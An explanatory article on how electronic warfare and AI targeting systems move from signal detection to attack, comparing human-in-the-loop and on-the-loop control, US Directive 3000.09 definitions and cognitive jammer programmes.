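# Autonomy in electronic warfare and targeting systems, and how human oversight of target selection can be specified

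## How does a military system get from a signal to a target?

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense an opponent's signals, disrupt them, or protect one's own. It now involves radar, satellite links, drone controls and heat-seeking missiles, and much of it runs on software. A receiver picks up a transmission, a program compares it with stored examples and labels it, and another program may add it to a list of targets. AI targeting platforms do something similar with drone video and satellite images. It is often hard to say at what point between sensing and attack the target was chosen, or who chose it.

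Armed forces use the word "targeting" for everything that leads up to a strike, as well as the strike itself. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the media and the public usually picture targeting as the final act of force, such as an airstrike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, and treats it as a command function that needs the commander's own involvement. The same doctrine defines a target as anything "considered for possible engagement", so a radar can be a target hours before anyone fires at it. Target selection is a narrower term for the decision to act on a particular object, person or emitter (anything that sends out radio energy, such as a radar, a radio or a drone's control link).

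### Finding and naming an emitter

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) divides electronic warfare into three branches. Electronic support searches for transmissions, identifies them and locates their sources for immediate uses such as warning and targeting. Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working despite interference, for example by using radios that hop between frequencies. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy, or missiles that home on a radar's emissions, against an opponent's people and equipment.

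A jammer that stops a roadside bomb from receiving its trigger signal is classed as electronic attack, even though its only purpose is to protect the convoy. The category also includes homing missiles, so the term "electronic attack" is a very poor guide to how much damage to expect.

Targets usually enter the process through electronic support. The receiver measures the signal's frequency, pulse length, pulse repetition rate and modulation. Staff then compare these with the electromagnetic order of battle, a record of which units transmit, with what equipment and from where. Under the U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), they should send intelligence staff any signal they cannot match. An aircraft under threat has no time for this, so its equipment automatically compares the signal with a stored threat library.

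People build that library well in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) is old but describes the division of labour clearly. Intelligence centres merged signal measurements into a database, specialist centres used it to prepare software changes, and the operations directorate of each major command approved those changes for equipment in the field. A pilot who sees a threat symbol in the cockpit is relying on all of these people. The process is slow. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) argued that aircraft facing the most advanced threats need new responses within seconds to minutes, and they examined machine learning that would adapt the software in flight. The aircraft would then identify some signals that analysts would otherwise have identified.

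Air University's *Implementing ML & AI for Automatic ELINT Identification*, a short US Air Force research note, reports that automated equipment has trouble telling land-based emitters from airborne ones where signals are dense. Operators can eventually tell them apart, but in wartime the delay would probably mean heavy losses, according to the note. It gives no error rate, so it is evidence that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size.

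Locating the transmitter is a separate problem. One receiver gives only a line of bearing, an approximate direction. Two bearings that cross give a "cut", or general location, and three or more give a "fix". Because no bearing is exact, three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. U.S. Army staff draw a circle around the triangle and assume that the transmitter is inside it. The sideways error grows with distance. It is roughly R × θ for a small angular error of θ radians at range R, or about 350 metres for one degree at 20 kilometres. Extra bearings shrink the circle, but coastlines bend radio waves and buildings reflect them. If several bearings are off for the same reason, the circle can be small and in the wrong place.

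### The steps from detection to attack

The process has eight steps: detect, classify, locate, prioritise, nominate, approve, engage and assess. Detecting means noticing that a signal or object is there. Classifying means assigning it to a type, and often to a side. Staff or software then locate it and prioritise it against other candidates. Nominating means passing it to a person or headquarters with authority to approve it. Once it is approved, forces engage it by jamming or striking, then assess whether the engagement worked.

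Armed forces divide the path from signal to target in different ways, which reflect where they think decisions are made. For targets that turn up too late for the day's plan, the U.S. Air Force uses six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Positive identification and location fall under "fix". Checks against the no-strike list, estimates of civilian damage and approval come later, under "target". Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), also places positive identification under "fix" for such targets. The approving officer therefore receives an object that has already been identified, and the Air Force regards that identification as crucial to having a valid target.

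The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) uses four steps: decide, detect, deliver, and assess. Before detection, the commander and staff decide which kinds of target matter most, what weapon suits each, and what standards a report must meet, such as how accurate the location has to be. If a report falls short of these standards, the unit treats it as an indication that a target may be there and does not attack on it.

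When the process has to run faster, fewer people are likely to look at the target. The Air Force's ordinary plan typically covers a 24-hour cycle, but under its doctrine an unplanned target may require the whole process to finish in minutes, with several steps running at once. If the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the attack may follow without lengthy coordination or approval. Commanders can also give an aircrew the authority to engage, along with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon.

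### Label, ranking, recommendation, action

Software can contribute four quite different things along this path, and public discussion often runs them together under the phrase "AI picks the targets".

A label states what something is, such as "air-defence radar, 90%". A ranking puts candidates in order. A recommendation is a proposed response, such as jamming this radar with that aircraft. An action is the response itself, carried out by the machine. One screen can show several of these together. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models in the US military's Maven Smart System draw yellow boxes around possible targets, an algorithm ranks and proposes the aircraft or weapons for a strike, and a user orders the strike.

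Some identification labels do more than others to determine whether an object is attacked. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of combat identification: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. Identifying an object as "radar of type K" doesn't determine whether to attack it, but labeling it "hostile" nearly does if the rules of engagement permit attacks on anything hostile.

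A ranking can affect target selection even without recommending a target. If forty candidates arrive and the staff have time to examine only five, the ranking determines which thirty-five go unexamined.

Software can also go straight from label to action, without giving anyone a list or proposal to consider. According to the U.S. Army's description, a follower jammer stays silent until it detects a transmission on frequencies its operators have set, then jams automatically. The operators make their choice when they configure those frequencies.

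### Jamming a target and striking it

Once staff have located a transmitter through electronic support, Army doctrine allows the commander to direct "lethal or nonlethal fires" at it. The Air Force applies its six steps to both kinds of engagement. The two have very different consequences if the label is wrong.

The main effects of jamming last only while the jammer is transmitting and within range. An operator who has jammed the wrong radar can switch off the jammer, and the radar will work again. A missile strike cannot be reversed this way, and neither can some electronic attacks, since lasers and high-power microwaves can permanently destroy equipment.

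Jamming does not usually injure anyone directly, but it can cause harm indirectly. Barrage jamming covers every frequency in a band, including any that friendly forces or civilians are using, which is one reason army staffs keep a list of frequencies to protect. Jamming can also be part of a lethal operation, for example by blinding an air-defence radar so that bombers can get past.

Jamming and striking also differ in how much time they allow. Vedula and colleagues' "seconds to minutes" refers to threats that change their signals during a flight, and a jammer that waits for a headquarters to reply may be useless against them. A strike on a radar site can often wait for a second look, although a mobile launcher may move in the meantime. Together, these differences make a much better case for automatic jamming than for automatic striking, and an approval procedure that is adequate for jamming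 may be far too weak for a strike.

Jamming and striking also require different information. Electronic support finds transmitters, while a jammer works on receivers. A radar's transmitter and receiver are usually in the same place, but on a radio link, the receiver that the jammer must overpower may be kilometres from the transmitter. For a strike on the transmitter, the accuracy of its position and what else is nearby matter more.

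### One radar, step by step

Suppose an air headquarters' sensors pick up forty emitters in an hour, including a radar that has just switched on. The software matches the radar to a library entry for an air-defence radar with 90% confidence, combines bearings from three receivers to place it within 200 metres, and puts it at the top of a list of five. A duty officer then reads the list. This example is invented, but each step has a counterpart in the doctrine above.

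| Step | What software has already settled | What a person could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Which of the received signals count as a detection | To search other frequencies or move a sensor |
| Classify | The match, the 90% score, and that 90% clears the cut-off | To have an analyst examine the pulses, or ask who else uses this type of radar |
| Locate | The position and the size of the circle | To wait for another bearing or a camera image |
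| Prioritise | First place for this radar, and the absence of 35 other emitters from the screen | To change the order or open the full list |
| Nominate | The radar's appearance on the list, with a proposed strike | To hold it back and keep listening to it |
| Approve | Which facts and options the screen displays | To approve, refuse, wait, or jam instead |
| Engage | The aim point or the jamming frequency | To call off the attack, if the weapon allows it |
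| Assess | That the radar has stopped transmitting | Whether the strike destroyed it or its crew switched it off |

Army staff should consult their intelligence colleagues before they nominate an emitter as a target, because an enemy radar that keeps transmitting is also a source of intelligence, and destroying it ends the collection. A program that automatically lists every match skips this consultation unless someone has built it in.

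The two numbers on the screen are also less reliable than they look. A 90% match does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the radar is the type in the library. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of radars of this type and wrongly flags 5% of all other emitters. If 20 out of 200 emitters are of this type, it will flag 18 correctly and 9 wrongly, so a flagged emitter has a two-in-three chance of being the right type. Even a correct match does not establish whose radar it is, since both sides in a war may own the same model.

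A circle with a 200-metre radius covers about 12.6 hectares, which is enough room for a radar and many houses. If the headquarters uses the common engineering convention, in which the stated radius contains half of the results, the radar is as likely to be outside the circle as inside it.

Suppose the officer approves the strike. The system has a human in the loop, meaning that it cannot act without a person's approval (with a human on the loop, it would act unless someone stopped it). But software had already removed thirty-five of the forty emitters from view, identified the remaining five, ranked them and attached a proposal to the first. If the officer only accepted that proposal, software did most of the selection.

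A commander set the priorities, staff fixed the cut-off and analysts compiled the library before the software applied their instructions. Defenders of this arrangement can therefore argue, with considerable justification, that people made the important choices, which is why the Army puts "decide" first. But those people made decisions about kinds of radar. They did not know about this particular radar or what stands within 200 metres of it, and a sensible general rule can fit a particular case badly.

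The officer is the only person in the chain who is in a position to notice that. Under Air Force doctrine, staff at the approval stage should check that the target still serves the commander's objectives, falls within the rules of engagement and has an accurate location. An officer who can open the full list, call for another sensor and take ten minutes can make these checks and take back much of the control over target selection. With thirty seconds and a single highlighted row, the same officer can do little more than agree or refuse.

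## What separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop?

The duty officer with the list of five emitters was in the loop, so there would be no attack if the officer did nothing. If the same officer were on the loop, the screen, the list and the buttons could be identical, but the attack would go ahead unless the officer stopped it.

An operator may stay silent because they are busy with another target, unsure, or unable to get a message through. If an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator, a weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack. With a human on the loop, the jamming cuts off the only person who could stop the weapon, and it carries on unless its designers made a working link a condition for attacking. Jamming is routine in electronic warfare, so anyone who promises a human on the loop should also explain what the weapon does when the link fails.

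A supervisor's power to stop an attack also depends on when they learn of it. People use "on the loop" both for systems that show the supervisor a proposed attack, say, ten seconds before launch and for systems that first report it as the missile leaves. The supervisor can veto the attack in the first case, but in the second can only prevent the next launch, unless the missile accepts an abort command.

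### Levels of automation

Engineers were making finer distinctions than this in the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts while ignoring the person. In the version that later writers generally use, the loop terms belong near the middle:

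| Level | What the computer does | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still stop the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks | Out of the loop, in practice |

A single level of automation cannot describe a whole system, though. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also advised designers to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action before settling on a level.

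In the radar example, "human in the loop" describes only the choice of action, which is at level 5 because the officer must approve the strike. The analysis is close to level 8, because the officer would see the other thirty-five emitters only by opening the full list.

### The US categories

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, so newer wording may replace the definitions given here.

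A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons whose operators can intervene to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

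The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these categories with the loop terms, as many writers do. The pairing is useful but rough.

| Loop term | If the operator does nothing | Nearest US category | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | Semi-autonomous | The operator may select a group and leave the weapon to pick its members |
| On the loop | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon still counts as autonomous |
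| Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it | Autonomous, without supervision | A person still decided to activate the weapon |

Homing missiles fit this distinction worst. The Congressional Research Service counts "fire and forget" missiles as having a human in the loop, because a person identified the target. But some of these missiles lock on only after launch. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If another vehicle has driven into view by then, the missile may hit that instead, and nobody approves or vetoes the substitution. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what it is "intended" to engage.

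Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is still autonomous if an operator supervises it. A manufacturer who says that a drone isn't autonomous because an operator is watching it is using a different definition. The words "unacceptable levels of damage" allow some damage, so a supervisor who could stop a weapon only after its first wrong shot might satisfy the definition.

These categories mostly do not cover software used before the weapon itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets and point them out to its operator, as long as the operator still decides which to select. The Department of Defense directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a program that only ranks targets on a headquarters screen.

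Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that people still read the US definition as if it covered only the drone or the missile. They would extend it to software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close only part of the gap, because a platform that ranks forty targets and leaves a person to click "approve" would still not count as autonomous, however little the person did before clicking.

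### When proposals arrive faster than people can check them

If a system proposes 30 actions a minute and a person needs six seconds to check each one, the person can check 10 a minute, leaving 20 unchecked.

With a human in the loop, those 20 proposals wait. The queue grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes it holds 200, and a new proposal will wait another 20 minutes. By then the target may have moved. With a human on the loop, the 20 go ahead without delay, but two-thirds of the actions happen without anyone having looked at them.

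Suppose also that 5% of the proposals are wrong and that the person catches every wrong one they check. In the loop, the unit carries out an average of 9.5 correct actions a minute and no wrong ones. On the loop, it carries out an average of 28.5 correct actions a minute and one wrong one. A commander might well accept that error rate for short bursts of jamming, but with missiles it would mean 60 wrong strikes an hour.

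The supervisor on the loop may not even manage the ten checks. If the system allows four seconds for a veto and a check takes six, every action starts before the supervisor has finished checking it. The operator in the loop, with 200 proposals waiting, may be tempted to stop the queue growing by spending two seconds on each instead of six. A person would then approve every action, as the rules require, but after a third of the time a check takes. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

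Three people could check all 30 proposals if someone divided the list among them. The U.S. Navy has a different solution for the Phalanx, a gun that has defended its ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, as the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. The case for automatic mode is very strong here, because a missile will hit the ship if the operator doesn't get to it in time. The case is much weaker for a list of radar sites, many of which will still be there in ten minutes.

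### The tanks that scatter

An operator who selects a group lets the weapon pick individual members, so the semi-autonomous category depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class or type of target does not count, so an operator can send a semi-autonomous weapon against "those six tanks on the ridge" but not against "any tank of that model".

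In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan considers a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have broken formation to seek cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original selection. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

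A drone's camera cannot show which formation a tank belongs to. While the tanks stood together on the ridge, their position identified them. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if the six set off straight after the reconnaissance flight, each could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank in that area may recognise the model, but it cannot distinguish one of the six from a tank that belongs to another unit or was abandoned last week. In practice the drones would be attacking a type of target within an area, which the directive does not accept as a specific target group, even though the operator started with a proper one.

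If a surveillance aircraft had continuously tracked each of the six tanks since the approval, the drones could attack those tanks and no others, and the operator's selection would still hold.

The directive also partly remedies this by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else to break off or obtain further operator input. If a commander approved an attack on the ridge for the next 25 minutes, drones that find the ridge empty should abort or request a new decision. The rule restrains the drones very little if the commander approved an area of 300 square kilometres for the whole afternoon.

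The directive expressly rules out selecting classes as broad as "any armored vehicle," though Tan only infers from the Pentagon's examples that such a selection would probably be too broad. It is still unsettled how long a specific group stays specific after the operator selects it.

Emitters raise the same difficulty. An operator selects a particular radar, which then switches off. Ten minutes later, a radar of the same type starts transmitting four kilometres away. It could be the same radar, moved by truck, or a different one, and the operator cannot tell which from a match in the threat library.

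### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

Many weapons can do more on their own than their operators allow. Anduril, a US defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another through the company's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". But Tan, in Just Security, cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call once the drone has identified a potential target, which puts the operator in the loop.

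So the drone can work as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one. Both descriptions come from the manufacturer, and a 2023 interview is weak evidence of how military units use the drones now.

Examining a drone may not show whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. The difference may be a software setting or only a rule in the operator's orders. An update could change the setting across a whole fleet, and a crew under attack could ignore the rule. The Department of Defense partly accounts for this by generally requiring the same senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as for other autonomous weapons. Commanders must also use each weapon in the way its approval permits.

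In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. It combined human target selection with software that could complete an attack without an operator. According to Just Security, operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could adjust its flight path after losing its radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact.

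In US terms this looks semi-autonomous, provided that the software chose only among targets in the group the operator had selected. If it could have picked something outside the group once the signal was gone, the drone would have been autonomous for that part of the flight. Tan does not say which was the case. Parked aircraft are an easier problem than scattering tanks because they stay where the operator last saw them, so the operator's selection still describes the same objects a minute after the link has failed.

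### The case against talking about loops

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, thinks it may be time to stop using "in", "on" and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which Horowitz says its drafters left out on purpose. They instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In his view, the loop terms wrongly suggest that a person watches over the weapon continuously during the fight, which is not true of many ordinary weapons, such as artillery shells that nobody can call back once fired.

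Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile for places where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. Its seeker then uses a computer-vision algorithm to search for a target, and nobody can overrule it. Two accountable people have still exercised judgement, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, and Horowitz sees the smarter seeker as the only difference.

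The loop terms also don't distinguish between two levels of command. Someone always approves the mission, so there is always a human in the operational loop, even if there is none in the tactical loop when the missile picks its target. An official who promises "a human in the loop" could be referring to either level.

This argument seems largely right about vocabulary. The habit of classifying fire-and-forget missiles as "in the loop" is a good example of the confusion. The argument is less persuasive as an account of adequate control, because a commander approves an attack based on where the enemy is and who else is nearby, and both can change after launch.

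Suppose that each minute there is a 2% chance of a change that would have led the commander to refuse the strike. The chance that the approval is still sound after t minutes is 0.98 to the power t, which is 98% after one minute, 67% after twenty and 30% after an hour. The 2% rate is invented, and the real rate would be far lower over an empty sea than in a town. But the example shows how the same approval can be enough for a missile that flies for a minute and not enough for a drone that circles for an hour.

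Horowitz accepts some of this, arguing that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield and that an autonomous tank would probably need a large degree of human oversight and a narrow set of missions. A more troubling example from Horowitz is an uncrewed aircraft that is ordered to attack enemy bombers and fires at them once it has identified them. "Enemy bombers" is a class and not a specific group, so the commander has approved a rule without seeing any of the aircraft it will apply to. That could be reasonable if every airliner has left the airspace and the commander has good grounds to think that none will enter during the patrol.

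The directive's requirement to break off or obtain further input makes sense only if a decision made before launch can go out of date. Horowitz's missile, out of contact with everyone, could only break off, and it would have to detect the problem itself. With a clock and a navigation system, it could detect that it had run out of time or left its area, but not that the pilot of the aircraft ahead was trying to surrender.

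The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, according to a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that keeps the word but would require systems to allow supervision by human operators and to include methods for intervention or termination, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its passage was uncertain at the time. A missile that nobody can overrule after launch would seem to fail to meet that requirement, unless an automatic abort counts as a method of termination.

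## How much do jammers decide for themselves?

A jammer that protects an aircraft may have to start transmitting before the crew could read a warning, let alone approve a response. People therefore make most decisions about it before take-off, including which signals it may jam and how. Since at least 2010, US researchers have been trying to build jammers that work out some of this during flight.

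### How a jammer chooses its response

Jamming runs in a loop of five steps: sense, classify, select, transmit and assess. Suppose a radar on the ground starts tracking a military aircraft. The aircraft's software matches the radar to an entry in the threat library, then selects a technique. It might transmit noise to hide the aircraft's echo, or delayed copies of the radar's own pulses that make the aircraft seem farther away. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) explains that a radio jammer has a simpler task because it just tries to overpower the transmission.

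Assessing whether the jamming worked is harder. The software has no access to the radar operator's screen, so it has to infer the effect from what the radar transmits next. If the radar goes back to searching, the jamming may have broken its track, or the radar's crew may have turned to another aircraft.

Jammers differ mainly in where the technique comes from.

| Type of jammer | Source of the technique | Response to a signal outside the library | When a person can check the technique |
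|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library, manual response | An operator picks a stored technique | The receiver reports an unknown signal | Before the flight and just before jamming |
| Fixed library, automatic response | Software uses the technique stored for that radar | No tailored response | Before the flight |
| Adaptive | Software follows rules that people wrote for likely variations | It handles near matches but nothing beyond the rules | Before the flight, as a general rule |
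| Cognitive | Software predicts what will work and learns from the result | It tries a technique and adjusts | Afterwards, from recordings |

Airborne jammers normally responded automatically from a stored library when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to improve on that method. The agency was concerned that radars were becoming programmable and could transmit in ways that no analyst had recorded.

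In cognitive electronic warfare, software learns or adapts its response during use instead of relying only on a stored library. Vedula and colleagues distinguish it from adaptive electronic warfare by whether the software can retrain during use. An adaptive system might recognise a known radar even when a damaged antenna distorts its signal, because a programmer expected that kind of damage. A cognitive system could choose a response to a radar that isn't in any library.

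Companies use the word "cognitive" loosely. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum* reports a stricter test from Haigh, an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on the subject. To qualify, a system has to do all three of the following: assess the situation, make decisions and learn.

Learning in flight is difficult because the jammer gets few examples. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before an aircraft has observed it more than once. One solution is to train a large neural network on the ground, freeze most of it, and let the aircraft retrain only the last layer, which is much quicker. In one of Haigh's illustrations, a system can use nine countermeasures in several signal environments but has measured only a few of the combinations, so a model estimates how well the others would work. The jammer might then use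 a technique that nobody has tried on that radar, because the model scores it highest.

### What the software tries to maximise

Jamming works when enough of it reaches a receiver compared with the signal that the receiver needs. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio. For a radio link, its simplest form is:

J/S = (Pj ÷ Ps) × (Rs ÷ Rj)²

Pj and Ps are the powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and Rj and Rs are their distances from the receiver. The formula assumes similar antennas, clear paths and a shared channel.

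Suppose a 1-watt controller is flying a hostile drone 2 kilometres away, and a 20-watt jammer is 4 kilometres from the drone. The ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is 20 × (2 ÷ 4)², or 5. A paramedic's radio is 1 kilometre from the jammer and 5 kilometres from its own 10-watt base station. If the jamming covers the radio's channel just as strongly, the ratio there is (20 ÷ 10) × (5 ÷ 1)², or 50, which is ten times as high.

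Software that maximised the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone would raise the jammer's power, which would raise the ratio at the paramedic's radio by the same proportion. Waiting would interfere less with the paramedic's radio. Once the drone is 2 kilometres from the jammer and 4 from its controller, 1.25 watts is enough for a ratio of 5 at the drone, and the ratio at the paramedic's radio falls to about 3. But the drone is then 2 kilometres closer to its target. The formula doesn't account for the paramedic, so a commander has to decide how much of that risk to accept for the paramedic's sake.

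Engineers could add a limit on the ratio at other people's receivers, but they would need to know where those receivers are. A satellite-navigation receiver transmits nothing, so electronic support cannot find it.

The arithmetic is different against a radar, because the radar's signal travels out and back while the jamming travels only one way. When an aircraft with its own jammer halves its distance to the radar, the jamming arrives four times stronger and the echo sixteen times stronger, so the ratio of jamming to echo drops to a quarter. If the aircraft gets close enough, the radar will detect it through the jamming. More jamming power delays detection, as does a technique that the radar cannot filter out.

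A cognitive jammer can also learn from the apparent effect on its target. If its score rises whenever a radar loses track of the aircraft, the software will favour whatever produces that result. Interference with a nearby airport will not change the score unless someone has added a penalty for it and given the jammer a way to detect it.

### ARC, BLADE and later tests

DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) was meant to produce countermeasures to unfamiliar radars in real time. Military Embedded Systems reported that the software first had to isolate the unknown radar among hostile, friendly and neutral signals, and that the work was expected to lead to a new aircraft protection system within five years. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced a further $13.3 million for the company's share. BAE's programme manager told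 Shephard Media that the team had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment" and would next try the system against the most advanced US radars. A test of this kind can show that the method works against the radars the testers chose to reproduce, but it is much weaker evidence about an opponent's radar.

DARPA's *BLADE* (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare) dealt with radio communications. The software was meant to characterise a new radio threat, devise a countermeasure, and judge its effect from changes observable over the air. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) gives the company's account of a series of flight tests in which the system countered advanced wireless threats "in minutes, not months". This is the best public evidence of a jammer that meets all three of Haigh's conditions, although it comes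 from the developer.

Both programmes have ended. Vedula and colleagues, who finished their research in 2021, rated cognitive electronic warfare only midway up a scale of technical readiness, because nobody had yet fielded the algorithms and trained them on large amounts of real-world data.

Several of the tests since then have been about identifying signals. FlightGlobal reported that Raytheon flew its Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System on an F-16 in December 2024. The system adds AI models to the company's existing radar warning receivers. Raytheon expected procurement to begin in early 2025, according to a company release carried in ASDNews' *Raytheon Demo 1st-Ever AI/ML-Powered Radar Warning Receiver* (2025), but this forecast doesn't show that any squadron has the system. It analyses threats, and later versions are intended to actively counter them, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S.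 Tests World’s 1st AI-Powered Radiation Warning Receiver*.

The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) describes a similar test in Nevada. An AI model resolved ambiguities between emitters, an automated tool labelled new emitters, and the developer could retrain the model "within minutes" and load it for the next flight. This is much faster than a usual library update, which takes months. But the learning took place between flights, and the software identified emitters without choosing how to jam them.

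Two other tests come closer to automatic jamming. Lockheed Martin (2023) and the University of Iowa had AI agents carry out a jamming task in a simulated air-to-ground mission, using two L-29 jets with pilots aboard as stand-ins for drones. In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) and Shield AI flew a drone called Green Wolf, which carries electronic attack equipment. L3Harris announced that uncrewed aircraft had "detected, analyzed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention". In the response the company described, software rerouted the drones behind through a safe zone. A reader who saw only the headline about "autonomous electronic warfare" might think that the drone had picked a radar and jammed it.

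By late 2026, companies had shown software that identifies unfamiliar emitters in flight, and a few developers had reported trials of automatic jamming. This evidence doesn't establish that any force has a jammer in service that devises its own response to an unknown radar, though one may exist in secret. In 2020 The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* presented it as plausible that such software was behind NEMESIS, a secretive US Navy programme, but this was an inference from what the programme would need.

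### What reprogramming in flight would take

The U.S. Air Force asked Vedula and colleagues how it could update electronic warfare software much faster. The experts they interviewed put the average time to write a threat-library update at six months, or within a week for an emergency if the intelligence already existed. Testing an update for the F-16 took another year on average. The researchers examined four technologies that would have to develop together before an aircraft could reprogram itself:

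- **Learning algorithms** would interpret unfamiliar signals and choose responses. Commercial AI methods transfer poorly because there are few well-labelled recordings of hostile radars.
- **Data pipelines** would collect recordings from many aircraft and get them to the people who train the models. Many older aircraft lack recorders or storage for this, and each type of sensor measures signals slightly differently.
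- **Modular flight software** would let engineers replace one electronic warfare program without retesting everything else. At present an update can require new safety checks across much of the aircraft's software.
- **Onboard computing** would run the algorithms without a link to a data centre, within tight limits on size, weight and electrical power.

The case studies help readers judge announcements about AI jammers. A company with an excellent algorithm may still be years from an aircraft that can use it, because the surrounding software takes a year to approve. Vedula and colleagues recommended starting with surveillance aircraft and stored recordings instead of fighter cockpits, where mistakes would matter more.

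They also raised a problem for anyone who has to approve such a system. Two aircraft could leave the same base with identical software, meet different signals, and reach different conclusions about whether an emitter is a threat. Within days, neither would be running the version that an officer had approved. Haigh proposes testing the learning process as well as its product, for example by measuring how quickly the system learns and whether it stays stable. This is sensible, but commanders would have to trust a process that produces behaviour they have not seen.

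### What people still decide

No operator could choose a modern jammer's waveform by hand, because a single transceiver has more than 1,000 adjustable parameters by Haigh's count, and the decisions take milliseconds or less. People can still decide which emitters a jammer may attack, when, where and with how much power. Command systems such as Russia's Bylina may then divide the targets among several jammers.

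The choice of emitter is the hardest of these to keep under human control. If a commander authorises jamming "hostile radars", software will usually decide which radars are hostile. Vedula and colleagues expect cognitive systems to classify some emitters as threats by their behaviour, without identifying them. Their example is a radar that suddenly switches on, changes its waveform and keeps its main beam on a moving aircraft. A neutral country's warship might do the same when a foreign jet flies past. Some radars also use signals that resemble commercial communications, so a jammer could target a civilian network by mistake.

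Haigh thinks that many people are "too inclined" to rule out AI decisions in the field, given that an unfamiliar emitter can be lethal in under a minute. Haigh points out that the Kalman filter, a generic algorithm for estimating a system's parameters, is a form of machine learning. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no learning software at all, but it doesn't settle much about target selection, since estimating where an aircraft is and deciding whether to attack it are different tasks.

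Armed forces already have controls on jamming, which they developed for human operators. *Control Mechanisms*, an undated text apparently written for U.S. Army training, describes on-off control, which lets a headquarters start or stop jamming missions immediately. It also sets out three classes of frequency that jammers should avoid, which U.S. forces combine in a joint restricted frequency list. If jamming causes trouble anyway, the order for units to stop uses the code words "CEASE BUZZER".

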